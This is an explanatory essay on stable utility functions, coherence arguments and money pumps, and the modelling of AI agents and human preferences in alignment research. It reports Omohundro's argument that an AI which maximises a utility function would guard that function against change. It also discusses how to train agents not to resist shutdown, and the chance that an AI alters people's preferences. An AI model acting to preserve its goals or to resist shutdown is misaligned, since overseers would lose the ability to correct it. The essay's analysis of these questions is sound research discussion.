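# Stable utility functions as models of agents and of human preferences in AI alignment

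## Preferences, utility functions and expected utility

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes an agent prefers. Economists have long used such functions to describe how people spend and gamble. Theorists in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want, have borrowed them. They often model an advanced AI as an agent that maximises the expected value of one fixed utility function. Some have also proposed giving an AI a utility function that represents what people want, so that it has a definite goal.

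People are hard to represent with a utility function because their preferences change, and a persuasive AI system might be one cause of that change. This is why a *stable* utility function is of interest, meaning one that stays the same over time and does not change when somebody influences the person it describes. Whether that helps depends a good deal on what a utility function is, and the concept is narrower than its name suggests.

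A preference is a ranking of one option above another by some agent, which may be a person, a firm or a program. $A \succsim B$ means that the agent finds $A$ at least as good as $B$, $A \succ B$ that it strictly prefers $A$, and $A \sim B$ that it finds the two equally good. Many economists identify a preference with a disposition to choose, while most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, take it to be a judgement that explains the choice. If a smoker lights a cigarette while wishing she wouldn't, she prefers smoking on the economists' view but quite possibly prefers abstaining on the philosophers' view.

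If nothing were ever uncertain, a ranking would be nearly all anyone needed. Give the worst option a 1, the next a 2, and so on up; the numbers 1, 2 and 300 would do just as well as 1, 2 and 3, since only their order means anything. But most real choices carry risk. Decision theorists treat a risky option as a *lottery*, a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The *expected utility* of a lottery $p$ is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

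$$EU(p) = \sum_o p(o)\,u(o).$$

For that average to mean anything, the gaps between the numbers have to mean something too.

### Three holidays

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Asking her for a number won't tell us how much more she likes Bangkok than Amsterdam. The philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, suggested asking people about gambles instead.

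Fix the top of the scale at 1 and the bottom at 0, so $u(\text{Cardiff}) = 1$ and $u(\text{Amsterdam}) = 0$. Now offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. If the lottery is almost sure to yield Cardiff she takes it, and if it is almost sure to yield Amsterdam she takes Bangkok. Somewhere in between she finds the two equally good. Say this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. Then

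$$u(\text{Bangkok}) = \tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 0 = \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

We can use that one measurement to predict a choice she has never faced. Suppose a travel agent offers her package X, a 60% chance of Bangkok and a 40% chance of Amsterdam, or package Y, a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam. The expected utility of X is $0.6 \times 0.75 = 0.45$, and that of Y is 0.5, so she should take Y.

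The same answer follows without mentioning utility. She finds Bangkok exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, so that lottery can replace Bangkok in package X. X then amounts to a 45% chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, while package Y gives her a 50% chance of Cardiff. Her ranking of the cities alone is not enough to predict her choice. If her break-even chance had been 0.9, she would have ranked the cities in the same order, but X would be equivalent to a 54% chance of Cardiff, and the prediction would be that she chooses X.

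### The four axioms and the theorem

The reasoning above assumed several things about the traveller. In the 1940s, von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that the method works in general exactly when an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms. Below, $p$, $q$ and $r$ are any lotteries (a certain outcome counts as a lottery with one prize), and $\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r$ is the compound lottery that yields $p$ with probability $\alpha$ and $r$ otherwise.

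Completeness means that the agent can compare any two lotteries:

$$p \succsim q \quad\text{or}\quad q \succsim p.$$

Completeness allows a person to find two options equally good, but not to have no view on how they compare. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, illustrate the difference with someone who would be equally satisfied with an apple or a banana and someone who cannot compare justice and mercy at all. If a preference is just a choice, completeness holds automatically, because a person who has to pick will pick something. If a preference is a judgement, there must be many pairs of options on which people have never formed one.

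Transitivity rules out preferences that run in a circle:

$$\text{if } p \succsim q \text{ and } q \succsim r, \text{ then } p \succsim r.$$

The usual argument against circular preferences is the money pump, a series of trades that drains money from anyone who has them. Some philosophers still have doubts. A buyer might prefer car A to B for speed, B to C for safety, and C to A for looks, without feeling confused.

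Continuity is what guaranteed the traveller a break-even point:

$$\text{if } p \succsim q \succsim r, \text{ then } \alpha p + (1-\alpha) r \sim q \text{ for some } \alpha \in [0,1].$$

It implies that no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse every gamble involving it, however small the risk. Many people find this hard to accept when the bad outcome is death and the prize is \$10, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a \$10 bill, which carries a small risk of death.

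Independence, finally, is what allowed the swap inside package X. For any $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1,

$$p \succsim q \iff \alpha p + (1-\alpha) r \succsim \alpha q + (1-\alpha) r.$$

Suppose a coin flip gives chocolate on tails. An agent that prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer getting an apple on heads to getting a banana on heads, because the chocolate is the same in both cases.

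People violate the independence axiom quite reliably, even though it sounds innocuous. The economist Maurice Allais gave the classic example in 1953. In one version, one of a hundred tickets is drawn. The first choice is between \$2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, \$2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and \$2,400 on the rest. Many people take the certain money. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, which leaves a 34% chance of \$2,400 against a 33% chance of \$2,500. Many of the same people now choose the \$2,500 gamble. No utility function fits both choices, because with $u(\$0)$ set at 0, the first implies $0.34\,u(\$2{,}400) > 0.33\,u(\$2{,}500)$ and the second implies the reverse.

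The theorem is that these four conditions are exactly enough. An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function $u$ on outcomes such that, for all lotteries $p$ and $q$,

$$p \succsim q \iff \sum_o p(o)\,u(o) \;\ge\; \sum_o q(o)\,u(o).$$

The utility function is unique up to a positive linear rescaling, which means $u$ can be replaced by $au + b$, with $a > 0$, but by no other function. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. With $4u + 1$, the traveller's cities score 1, 4 and 5, package X has an expected utility of 2.8 and package Y has one of 3, so she still chooses Y.

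Because utilities can be rescaled, no outcome has an absolute utility, and utilities are not comparable across people. Two travellers may agree on every lottery over the three cities even though one dreams of visiting Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least. An AI meant to serve many people would need some further principle before it could add their utilities together.

Dropping any one of the axioms also changes the kind of representation available. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) drop continuity in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, with AI safety in mind. By a theorem that Melvin Hausner published in 1954, an agent that satisfies the other three axioms still maximises utility, but each utility is a list of numbers. The agent compares two lists by their first entries and uses later entries only to break ties. An agent that refuses any added chance of a catastrophe, however small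 the chance and whatever the reward, has preferences of this kind, and no assignment of a single number to each outcome can represent them.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is also limited to lotteries whose probabilities are given, as in a casino. When they aren't given, an agent has to rely on its own beliefs about what is likely. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a related theorem, with more axioms, that derives both a probability function and a utility function from an agent's preferences.

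### What the theorem compresses

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, interprets the axioms as showing how briefly one can describe a way of choosing, rather than as revealing a quantity that rational agents pursue.

An agent's preferences over $N$ possible outcomes can be described by listing what it picks from every pair, which takes $N(N-1)/2$ entries, or 499,500 for a thousand outcomes. If its choices are transitive, a ranking with a thousand entries gives the same information. No list could cover all the choices between lotteries, because even two outcomes allow uncountably many lotteries, one for each probability between 0 and 1. But if the agent satisfies the axioms, $N$ numbers and the rule for averaging them are enough to determine all these choices. (Shah concedes that a real number may need infinitely many digits to write down.) In the traveller example, two of the three numbers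 were set by convention, so a single measured value, 3/4, fixes her choice between any two lotteries over the three cities.

On this reading, the theorem doesn't restrict which outcomes get high utilities, so someone who wants to help people and someone who wants to poison them can both satisfy the axioms. "Maximise your expected utility" is also odd advice, because an agent that satisfies the axioms and chooses what it prefers already does so, while an agent that violates them has no such function to maximise.

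### One name for three things

Much confusion in this area comes from using "utility function" for quite different things.

The theorem summarises an agent's choices using numbers that the agent need not have in mind, such as the traveller's 3/4. The Encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory* points out that rational decision makers merely act *as if* they maximised expected utility, and may not even have the concept.

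Engineers often use "utility function" to mean a quantity that a system computes. A chess program, for example, may score the positions it can reach and pick the move with the best score. The score is stored in memory, where a programmer can inspect or change it, and it helps cause the move. A utility function that summarizes an agent's choices may not match any score the agent computes. An agent may choose consistently without computing a score, and a program may compute a score but search so badly that another function fits its moves better.

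Utility can also mean a standard of what is good for someone. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick used the word for pleasure or happiness. The philosopher John Broome uses it for objective betterness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains, whereas most decision theorists now mean only a measure of preference. If a parent would rather die than let a child die, a function fitted to the parent's preferences ranks the parent's death above the child's, but this doesn't show that dying would be more pleasant for the parent. *Expected utility* (Quiggin, 2002) records that von Neumann and Morgenstern denied any normative significance to the cardinal nature of their function, meaning the relative sizes of the differences between its values, and that Savage warned readers against confusing it with the older notion of utility.

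A plan to give an AI a human utility function uses the phrase "utility function" in all three senses. The designers fit a function to a person's choices, program the AI to compute it, and defend the result as good for the person. Each step needs its own argument. The online essay *What are we assuming about utility functions?* separates some of the hypotheses involved: that a human-level AI will behave as if it maximised a utility function, that a far more capable AI will do so, that utility functions are often a useful model of human preferences, and that a person's values would converge on some utility function given enough time and resources to reflect. The essay describes the arguments connecting these hypotheses as somewhat tenuous, which seems right.

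### Utility and reward

Reward is a related term that also causes confusion. Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system receives a numerical score at each step and adjusts its behaviour to accumulate more. The reward function is the rule that produces the scores. Usage varies, and Shakerinava and colleagues treat "utility" and "reward" as interchangeable, but it helps to distinguish them because a utility function scores a whole outcome, while a reward function scores a step. As *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes, theorists usually apply the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem to single decisions, while reinforcement learning deals with sequences of them.

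Bowling and colleagues show how to get from one to the other. Let the outcomes be *histories*, whole sequences of situations and actions. If an agent's preferences over lotteries of histories satisfy the four axioms, each history $h$ has a utility $u(h)$, and the reward for a further step $t$ can simply be the change in utility that the step brings:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h),$$

where $h \cdot t$ is the history $h$ with $t$ added at the end. Add up the rewards along the way, and everything cancels except the utility of the final history minus that of the empty one. The catch is that the reward for a step depends on everything that came before it, and computing it may take a complete memory of the past.

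Engineers generally want something simpler, a reward that depends only on the latest step, but some sensible preferences can't be represented this way. For example, a holidaymaker with two days who wants variety prefers a hike followed by a swim to two hikes, and a swim followed by a hike to two swims. A utility function over histories can represent these preferences. But if the reward depends only on the day's activity, her first preference requires a higher reward for swims than for hikes, and her second requires the opposite. Bowling and colleagues prove that a latest-step reward, with a discount on later rewards that may vary from step to step, exists only if preferences satisfy a fifth axiom. In its simplest form, this axiom requires that an agent facing two equally likely histories not care which of them gets an extra step added at the front.

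They also separate the case in which an agent maximises its own preferences from the case in which the preferences belong to a designer and a different agent does the maximising. An AI acting on a human utility function falls under the latter, and there the person with the preferences is also part of the world that the AI can act on. The proposal that a stable function would make this safe, for which the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong has supplied an argument, comes down to four steps:

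1. An AI acts on an objective.
2. Some utility function fits human choices.
3. Such a function is stable where people are not.
4. An AI that acts on this function would have no reason to change people.

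## Why theorists model capable agents as maximising expected utility

An agent that satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms behaves as if it maximised expected utility. The theorem gives no reason to expect that a powerful AI will satisfy them, and plenty of people don't. Alignment theorists who expect it anyway usually rely on the *coherence argument*. Preferences are coherent when they satisfy the axioms, and the idea is that an agent without coherent preferences wastes things it values. Say that one strategy dominates another if it leaves the agent better off in some respect the agent cares about and worse off in none. Then the argument runs as follows:

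1. An agent that we can't represent as maximising expected utility will, in some situations, follow a dominated strategy.
2. Sufficiently capable agents don't follow dominated strategies.
3. So we can represent sufficiently capable agents as maximising expected utility.

The argument is simple and has been very influential. It's also weaker than many of the people who used it thought.

### Paying to go in a circle

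Suppose Ada prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and would pay at least a cent to swap any of these fruits for one she prefers. She starts with an apple and a dollar. A trader offers her a cherry for the apple and a cent, then a banana for the cherry and a cent, and finally an apple for the banana and a cent. She accepts all three trades and now has an apple and 97 cents. After 33 rounds of these trades, she has an apple and one cent.

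This is a money pump, and refusing every trade would have dominated what Ada did. No utility function fits her preferences, because it would need $u(\text{apple}) > u(\text{banana}) > u(\text{cherry}) > u(\text{apple})$. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, tells a similar story about pizza toppings and adds that the money can stand for wasted time. So the argument doesn't need a cunning trader, since someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can waste fuel travelling in a circle.

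Ada loses money partly because she looks only one trade ahead. Suppose she knows that the trader will make these three offers and leave as soon as she refuses one. She would accept the third offer if she reached it, so accepting the second means ending up with an apple. After the first trade she would have a cherry, which she prefers to an apple, so she would refuse the second offer and keep the cherry and 99 cents. Foresight protects her from this pump, so philosophers look for pumps that work even on people who know every offer in advance.

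### From circles to prices and probabilities

Avoiding circular preferences gives an agent only a ranking of its options. To show how utilities arise, Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, imagines a hospital administrator called Robert, who has \$100 million and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. His options include a \$1 million liver transplant that would save one child and a \$100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people. If he funds the transplant but not the machine, he could have saved two more lives and kept \$900,000 by doing the reverse. To rule out every mistake of this kind, he has to fund the options that cost less than some price per life and reject those that cost more, with some exceptions for purchases too big for his remaining budget. He may do this without ever thinking of that price, and he may find the idea of it offensive.

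Something similar holds for a person with several aims. Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then an orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. Her exchange rate was four apples per orange in the first trade, two in the second and three in the third, and she finishes with five apples and one orange. However much she likes oranges, she has lost three apples and gained nothing in return. Yudkowsky argues that whenever a person's trades fit no consistent set of exchange rates, some rearrangement of the trades would have yielded more of one fruit and no less of any other.

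He turns Allais's puzzle about risky choices into a money pump. Many people prefer \$1 million for certain to a 90% chance of \$5 million, yet prefer a 45% chance of \$5 million to a 50% chance of \$1 million. In his example, a switch has two settings, A for the certain million and B for the 90% gamble, and a coin toss decides whether the player gets to play. Before the toss, A amounts to a 50% chance of \$1 million and B to a 45% chance of \$5 million, so a player with these preferences pays a cent to move the switch from A to B. If the coin then allows her to play, A has become a certain million, and she pays another cent to move the switch back. Whichever way the coin lands, she would have done better to leave the switch alone.

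Yudkowsky says in a footnote that these are intuitive demonstrations, not proofs. He also concedes that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. But he suggests that an AI far more capable than us might still look coherent to us, because any circular behaviour would be too complicated for us to notice.

### Why an AI would bother

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems wouldn't leave a weakness like Ada's uncorrected, although an agent could. He expected self-improving systems to clarify their goals, represent them as utility functions and approximate rational economic behaviour.

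Omohundro explains his reasoning most clearly in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short talk. In a market, competitors look for one another's irrational habits and make money from them, which gives everyone a reason to drop those habits. Natural selection puts similar pressure on species. Both processes only remove weaknesses that some rival already exploits. An AI that can inspect and rewrite itself could also look for weaknesses that nobody has found yet. Omohundro expects it to remove them wherever that doesn't take too many resources, and he describes the fully rational economic agent as the limit of this process.

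*AI prediction case study 5*, a critique on the LessWrong forum, points out that the expected-utility theorem doesn't directly imply that an AI will be driven to become rational in this sense. An agent may lose assets because its preferences are incoherent, yet never try to fix them. The critique also identifies a hidden assumption in Omohundro's model, that agents want to improve themselves, and cites people who have no such desire as evidence against him.

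Omohundro also argues that an agent that maximises a utility function has a reason to protect that function from change, since a later version of the agent with a different function would work towards something else. His example is a book-loving agent that an arsonist turns into one that burns books. By the agent's original standards that would be a disaster, so it should guard against such changes.

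Omohundro expects an AI to keep its utility function fixed, with three exceptions. An agent might change a function that refers to its own contents, such as one that rewards the agent for every moment at which its stored function has the value zero. It might delete part of a very large function if it never expected to need that part. And an agent in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge even when revenge harms it, and let its rivals see this, so that they believe its threats. This argument covers only the AI's own function, and an AI whose goals stay fixed can still change what the people around it want.

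### Preferences with gaps

For more than a decade, writers on AI safety supported the coherence argument by citing "coherence theorems". The philosopher Elliott Thornley examined these theorems in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) and reported that none of them shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk following a dominated strategy.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links the axioms to a utility function and doesn't involve dominated strategies. The same is true of Savage's theorem. *Dutch book* arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain beliefs. Someone who gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails will value a promise of 0.8 apples either way at $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 1.04$ apples, and so will trade a whole apple for it. This is a good reason to have probabilities that sum to one, but it doesn't show that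 anyone's preferences are complete. The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky names as the real argument, does deal with dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive.

So completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options, needs another basis. It seems to hold automatically if a preference is just a choice, but Thornley (2025) argues in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that a pattern of choices can reveal a gap in an agent's preferences. The paper gives the example of a customer at an ice cream shop. On Monday the shop has pistachio and mint, and she sometimes picks one and sometimes the other. On Tuesday it has pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, and again she could pick either. On Wednesday the pistachio has run out, and she reliably picks the mint with chips over the plain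 mint.

She prefers the mint with chips ($A^+$) to the plain mint ($A$) and has no preference between the pistachio ($B$) and either of them. A utility function would need $u(B) = u(A)$, $u(B) = u(A^+)$ and $u(A^+) > u(A)$, which is impossible.

Suppose a customer has no preference between mint and pistachio ice cream, and still has none after chocolate chips are added to the mint, even though she prefers mint with chips to plain mint. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, and a single one is enough to violate completeness. It differs from indifference, because someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will take whichever pot gets an eleventh bill.

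Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such cases in 1997, and Johan Gustafsson discussed it in a 2022 book that uses money pumps to defend all four axioms. The customer begins with $A^+$ and knows which two trades she will be offered. The first is $B$ for her $A^+$, and she may accept because she has no preference between them. The second is $A$ for her $B$, and she may accept that too. She then has plain mint when she could have kept the mint with chips.

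But the customer could refuse either trade without acting against any preference, whereas Ada wanted each of hers. Thornley proposes that the customer never choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up $A^+$, this rule forbids her from choosing $A$, so she keeps the pistachio and loses nothing.

Thornley argues that the rule never forces her to act against her preferences, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Suppose she has turned down $X$ and has $Y$ and $Z$ left to choose from. The rule conflicts with her preferences only if she prefers $Y$ to $Z$ but the rule forbids $Y$ because $X \succ Y$. Then $X \succ Y \succ Z$, so both remaining options are worse than $X$. She would have foreseen this and kept $X$.

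The assumption that she knows the offers in advance matters a good deal. Suppose she gives up $A^+$ for pistachio, somebody drops the pistachio, and the shop has only plain mint and mint with raisins left. Both are worse than what she turned down, so the rule permits neither. Thornley replies that in cases without foresight, we can blame the loss on her ignorance instead of her preferences. That seems fair, but every real agent is ignorant in this way, so a usable version of the rule would have to be looser than the one in his proof.

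### The replies

Gustafsson holds that a rational person's preference between two options can't depend on the past. But the customer refuses to swap pistachio for plain mint only because she once had the mint with chips. Thornley responds in the 2025 paper that people who build AI systems don't need to settle whether this is irrational. They need to know whether an agent can make a plan and stick to it, and obviously it can. This seems right as an answer to the coherence argument, because that argument is a prediction about what capable agents will do. Thornley also points out that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so without completeness they don't establish those axioms.

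Continuity is hard to defend in this way even for an agent with no gaps. The agent from the previous section, which refuses any added chance of a catastrophe, would pay a cent to remove a 10% risk of one, and would pay the same to remove a 0.1% risk or a risk a billion times smaller than that. These payments may be extravagant, but the agent gets something it values for every cent, and the trades don't make it certain to end up worse off.

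Some readers objected to Thornley's title. One commenter on the post offered a small coherence theorem that draws a conclusion about preferences from the absence of money pumps. Suppose a function gives the amount of money an agent would pay to move from any possible world to any other, and suppose no loop of moves costs the agent money overall. Then if the agent would pay to go from $w_1$ to $w_2$ and from $w_2$ to $w_3$, it must demand payment to go from $w_3$ back to $w_1$, or the three moves would form a money pump. Thornley answered that the theorem rules out only circular preferences, which falls well short of establishing a utility function. The commenter had already granted that the theorem assumes completeness, because the function gives a price for every pair of worlds.

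By the end of the exchange, Thornley and the commenter agreed on the substance and still disputed only whether earlier writers had made a major error. Thornley accepted the commenter's view that coherence theorems can't show on their own that AI is dangerous. They agreed that one also has to argue that an AI will have goals at all, and that there are plausible arguments of other kinds for this.

Using the rule also gradually closes the gaps, a difficulty that neither of them raised. Once the customer has turned down $A^+$, she acts as though she preferred $B$ to $A$ for as long as she remembers turning it down. An agent with a long memory that has turned down thousands of options may have few gaps left that it can still act on. Its behaviour could then look much like expected-utility maximisation, with utilities that depend partly on the order in which the offers arrived.

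### Agents as committees

The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed another way to think about gaps in 2019. He models an agent as a committee of *subagents*, each with a complete utility function of its own and each with a veto. The committee prefers $Y$ to $X$ when

$$u_i(Y) \ge u_i(X) \text{ for every member } i, \text{ and } u_j(Y) > u_j(X) \text{ for at least one member } j.$$

A committee of two can reproduce the ice cream customer's preferences. One member likes rich flavours and gives pistachio a 3, mint with chips a 2 and plain mint a 1. The other likes fresh flavours and gives mint with chips a 3, plain mint a 2 and pistachio a 1. Both rank mint with chips above plain mint, so the committee does too. They disagree about how pistachio compares with the mints, so the committee has a gap between pistachio and each of the mints.

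Chang's pump fails against this committee. The committee won't swap its mint with chips for pistachio, because the member who likes fresh flavours vetoes the trade. If it had started with pistachio, the other member would have vetoed swapping that for mint. The committee's final flavour depends on which one it started with, so no single utility function fits its behaviour, yet it never makes a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Thornley notes that on views of this kind an agent without a preference keeps what it already has, and he objects that some choices have no obvious starting point. For example, a customer who has just entered the shop has no ice cream yet.

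Vetoes can also block projects that would together benefit everyone. Suppose a committee of two considers two projects. The first would give one member 10 units of utility and take 1 from the other, and the second would do the reverse. Each member vetoes the project that would harm them, so neither gains anything. If they had agreed in advance to pass both, each would have gained 9. A committee that can foresee its choices therefore has a reason to strike bargains. If it struck every bargain that would benefit a member without harming another, and could use lotteries where no definite plan was fair, it would act as though it maximised a weighted sum of its members' utilities, such as $w_1u_1 + w_2u_2$, which is itself a utility function.

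This is a better argument for coherence than the money pumps, because it gives an agent with gaps in its preferences a reason to close them that the agent would accept. But it works only if the members can foresee the opportunities and hold one another to the deal. Their preferences also don't determine the weights.

### Pressure, training and context

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argues roughly that incoherence leaves an agent worse off, so the agent will tend to reduce it. She was replying to Rohin Shah, who had argued that coherence arguments don't show that advanced AI will be goal-directed, meaning that it will consistently do whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Grace claims that incoherence creates a pressure in that direction. For example, if Ada notices that she is losing her dollar, she has a reason to make her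 preferences about fruit consistent.

The pressure to have consistent preferences can be weak, and other pressures can outweigh it. If Ada met the trader once a year, she'd lose only a few cents, and avoiding that loss might not be worth the effort of thinking hard about fruit. An inconsistency between two preferences does no harm if they never bear on the same decision. So how consistent a trained AI system becomes depends largely on which inconsistencies lower its score during training.

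Thornley's 2025 paper takes up this question because he wants to train agents to have gaps in their preferences, so that they don't resist being switched off. Such an agent would have preferences between courses of events that last equally long before shutdown, but none between courses of different lengths. He acknowledges that ordinary reinforcement learning may work against this. In the standard setting, the agent can always tell what situation it is in, and at least one best policy picks a single action in each situation. An agent trained to perfection there may never choose at random, in which case it has no gaps of the kind the ice cream customer has.

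But designers can change the setting. Thornley proposes giving the agent a lower reward for repeatedly choosing the same length, and preventing it from observing or remembering which lengths it chose before. Its best strategy is then to choose between lengths at random. He and his co-authors tried this on some simple reinforcement-learning agents and report that it worked well. This is limited evidence about large AI systems, but it shows that training an agent to score well needn't give it complete preferences. Whether it does depends on what the training rewards and what the agent can observe.

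Thornley does expect training to remove plain waste. Suppose an AI is fetching coffee, and the barista is equally likely to hand it either of two identical cups. Bribing the barista to make the right-hand cup more likely would waste the user's money, so training should discourage it. But there is no reason for training to give the AI a preference between the cups. The coherence argument, by contrast, treats avoiding waste and having complete preferences as though they came together. Thornley argues that his agent would still maximise expected utility, but while ignoring how likely each length is.

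*Shard theory*, which the researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, describes a less orderly result of training. On this view, reward strengthens whatever led to the rewarded action in the circumstances where it happened. The learner ends up with many values, or "shards", that influence its choices in some contexts and not in others. An AI assistant might learn to be careful with money when it shops for people and to be quick when it writes code. If no training task involves saving both money and time, it might never learn how much money a minute is worth.

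If the same assistant is given a month-long project in which it has to buy computing time to meet a deadline, the two habits conflict. It might overpay in the morning and waste hours to save a few dollars in the afternoon, much as Alice did with her oranges. Grace's pressure and the case for bargaining within a committee both apply again here. We would therefore expect an AI's preferences to become more consistent about trade-offs that it faces often and where mistakes hurt its performance, and to stay only partly consistent elsewhere. Training on longer and more varied work should make more of its preferences consistent, though nobody has shown that this process ends with one utility function that covers everything.

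### Where the model holds up

Maximising expected utility is still a serious candidate for a norm of how people ought to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the arguments for it into those based on representation theorems, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and those based on an agent's average results in the long run. Thornley's objection doesn't justify Alice's trades, but it does suggest that people who accept the norm for the preferences they have needn't form a preference about every pair of options they might face.

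Theorists can also treat the model as a limiting case, as physicists do with a frictionless surface. It should be most accurate for a system with one clear aim and many comparable options, where mistakes have serious consequences and are easy to see, such as a chess program. For a system with many aims learned in different contexts, the model leaves out things that may matter, and the theorems don't indicate how much error this introduces.

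The prediction that every sufficiently advanced AI will maximise expected utility has much less support than its popularity suggests. There is good reason to expect that capable systems won't keep giving up resources for no gain in situations they know well. But the claim that each of them must act on a single complete utility function is stronger, and it needs premises about foresight, bargaining or training that no coherence theorem provides.

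Designers who want to give an AI a human utility function don't need the stronger claim that other kinds of agent would turn into maximisers, because they would be building the maximiser themselves. They do need some assurance that the AI will keep the function they give it. Omohundro's argument that a maximiser protects its own goals is relevant to this, and it doesn't depend on the stronger claim. However, an AI that protects a good utility function would protect a mistaken one just as carefully.

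## The claim that some utility function fits any set of decisions

In an online discussion about what makes something an agent, Stuart Armstrong remarked that some utility function fits all the decisions a person makes in their life. Another participant replied that this didn't matter to them. They said that if a random glitch made them act a bit differently two years later, their decisions would fit a slightly different function, and they wouldn't care at all.

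Armstrong's remark is true and has a short proof. But a function that fits everything a person ever does also fits their mistakes, which don't reflect what the person wants. The argument for stable utility functions relies on the claim that some utility function fits human choices. That claim is trivial or substantial depending on what we let the function take into account.

### One function for every policy

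A *policy* is a rule that fixes what an agent does after every possible history of situations and actions. In 2018 Rohin Shah used a simple construction to show that every policy maximises some utility function. For a history $h$ and an action $a$, let

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Strictly speaking, $U$ is a reward function, because it scores single steps, and the utility of a whole history is the sum of those scores. An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, the highest possible score, so the policy maximises utility.

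The proof works for any policy. One of Shah's examples is a robot whose motors are connected to a random number generator, so all it does is twitch. It maximises a utility function that assigns the highest value to exactly those twitches. If the robot breaks down tomorrow, we can choose a function that assigns the highest value to breaking down at that moment.

A researcher who had published the same construction in an earlier paper pointed out a technical problem. Suppose a robot's policy is to switch itself off at the first step but, if it were still on after that, to beep at every step. Switching off scores 1 and ends the task. Staying on scores 0 at the first step, but a beep at the second step scores 1, so the totals are equal. If there is time for another beep, staying on scores 2 in total, and the policy no longer maximises the function we built for it.

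The remedy is to give an agent 0 at every later step once it departs from the policy. The robot then scores 0 for staying on, however often it beeps. More generally, an agent that first departs at step $k$ finishes with $k-1$ points, while the policy would have earned at least $k$. Shah replied that he had been assuming a task that never ends, in which case departing from the policy can't gain the agent any extra steps and either version works.

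The construction also applies to people, but the resulting function would be useless to an AI. Suppose designers built $U$ from the policy of Ada, the fruit trader's customer, and told an AI to maximise it. Whether the AI informed her, flattered her or lied to her, she would respond as her policy prescribes after that history and score 1. The AI would therefore have no reason to treat her one way rather than another, except perhaps to keep her making decisions for as long as possible. The function is perfectly stable, since influencing Ada never changes it, but it contains no information about what is good or bad for her.

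### Ada's trades reconsidered

No utility function over fruit and money fits Ada's circular trades, which cost her a cent a swap. But suppose her preferences concern histories, and let

$$u(\text{history}) = 2 \times (\text{swaps made}) - (\text{cents paid}).$$

One trip around the circle gives her $6 - 3 = 3$, and refusing to trade gives her 0. By the end she has made 99 swaps, each worth twice what it cost her. By her own standards she has lost nothing, and the trader has sold her something she likes.

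People who buy round trips pay to end up where they started. Grace, in her essay for AI Impacts, imagines an airline that boasts of having money-pumped a customer, who paid to go to Paris and then paid to come back. The customer isn't worried, because they wanted to visit Paris. Similarly, we can't tell whether the trader has exploited Ada unless we know whether she wants fruit or the experience of swapping it.

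Shah thinks this matters for the common worry that a slightly wrong utility function could lead to catastrophe. A function that gives each history a 1 or a 0 could be slightly wrong because it gives a 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe, which would not be a catastrophe. The worry applies to functions that are wrong about some broad concept, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality. These functions are a small and rather special class, so the fact that an AI maximises some utility function is not by itself a reason to expect a catastrophe.

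### How finely to describe an option

Philosophers had noticed the problem long before. Dreier argued in *Rational Preference* (1996) that nobody can reveal circular preferences through behaviour alone. Suppose a woman chooses X over Y on one occasion, Y over Z on another, and Z over X on a third. The Y she turned down and the Y she later chose were available at different times and may have differed in other ways she cares about, so they needn't have been the same option. Shah read Dreier's paper after publishing his own argument, and said it contained basically all of the technical content.

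A finer description of the options is sometimes obviously right. Mamou's *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (2018) discusses an example of Amartya Sen's in which a dinner guest chooses one of two desserts and the host gets the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. When offered the two apples, the guest politely takes the small one. These choices seem circular only if we leave out manners. Taking the big apple is rude when it leaves the host with the small one, but not when the host gets an orange.

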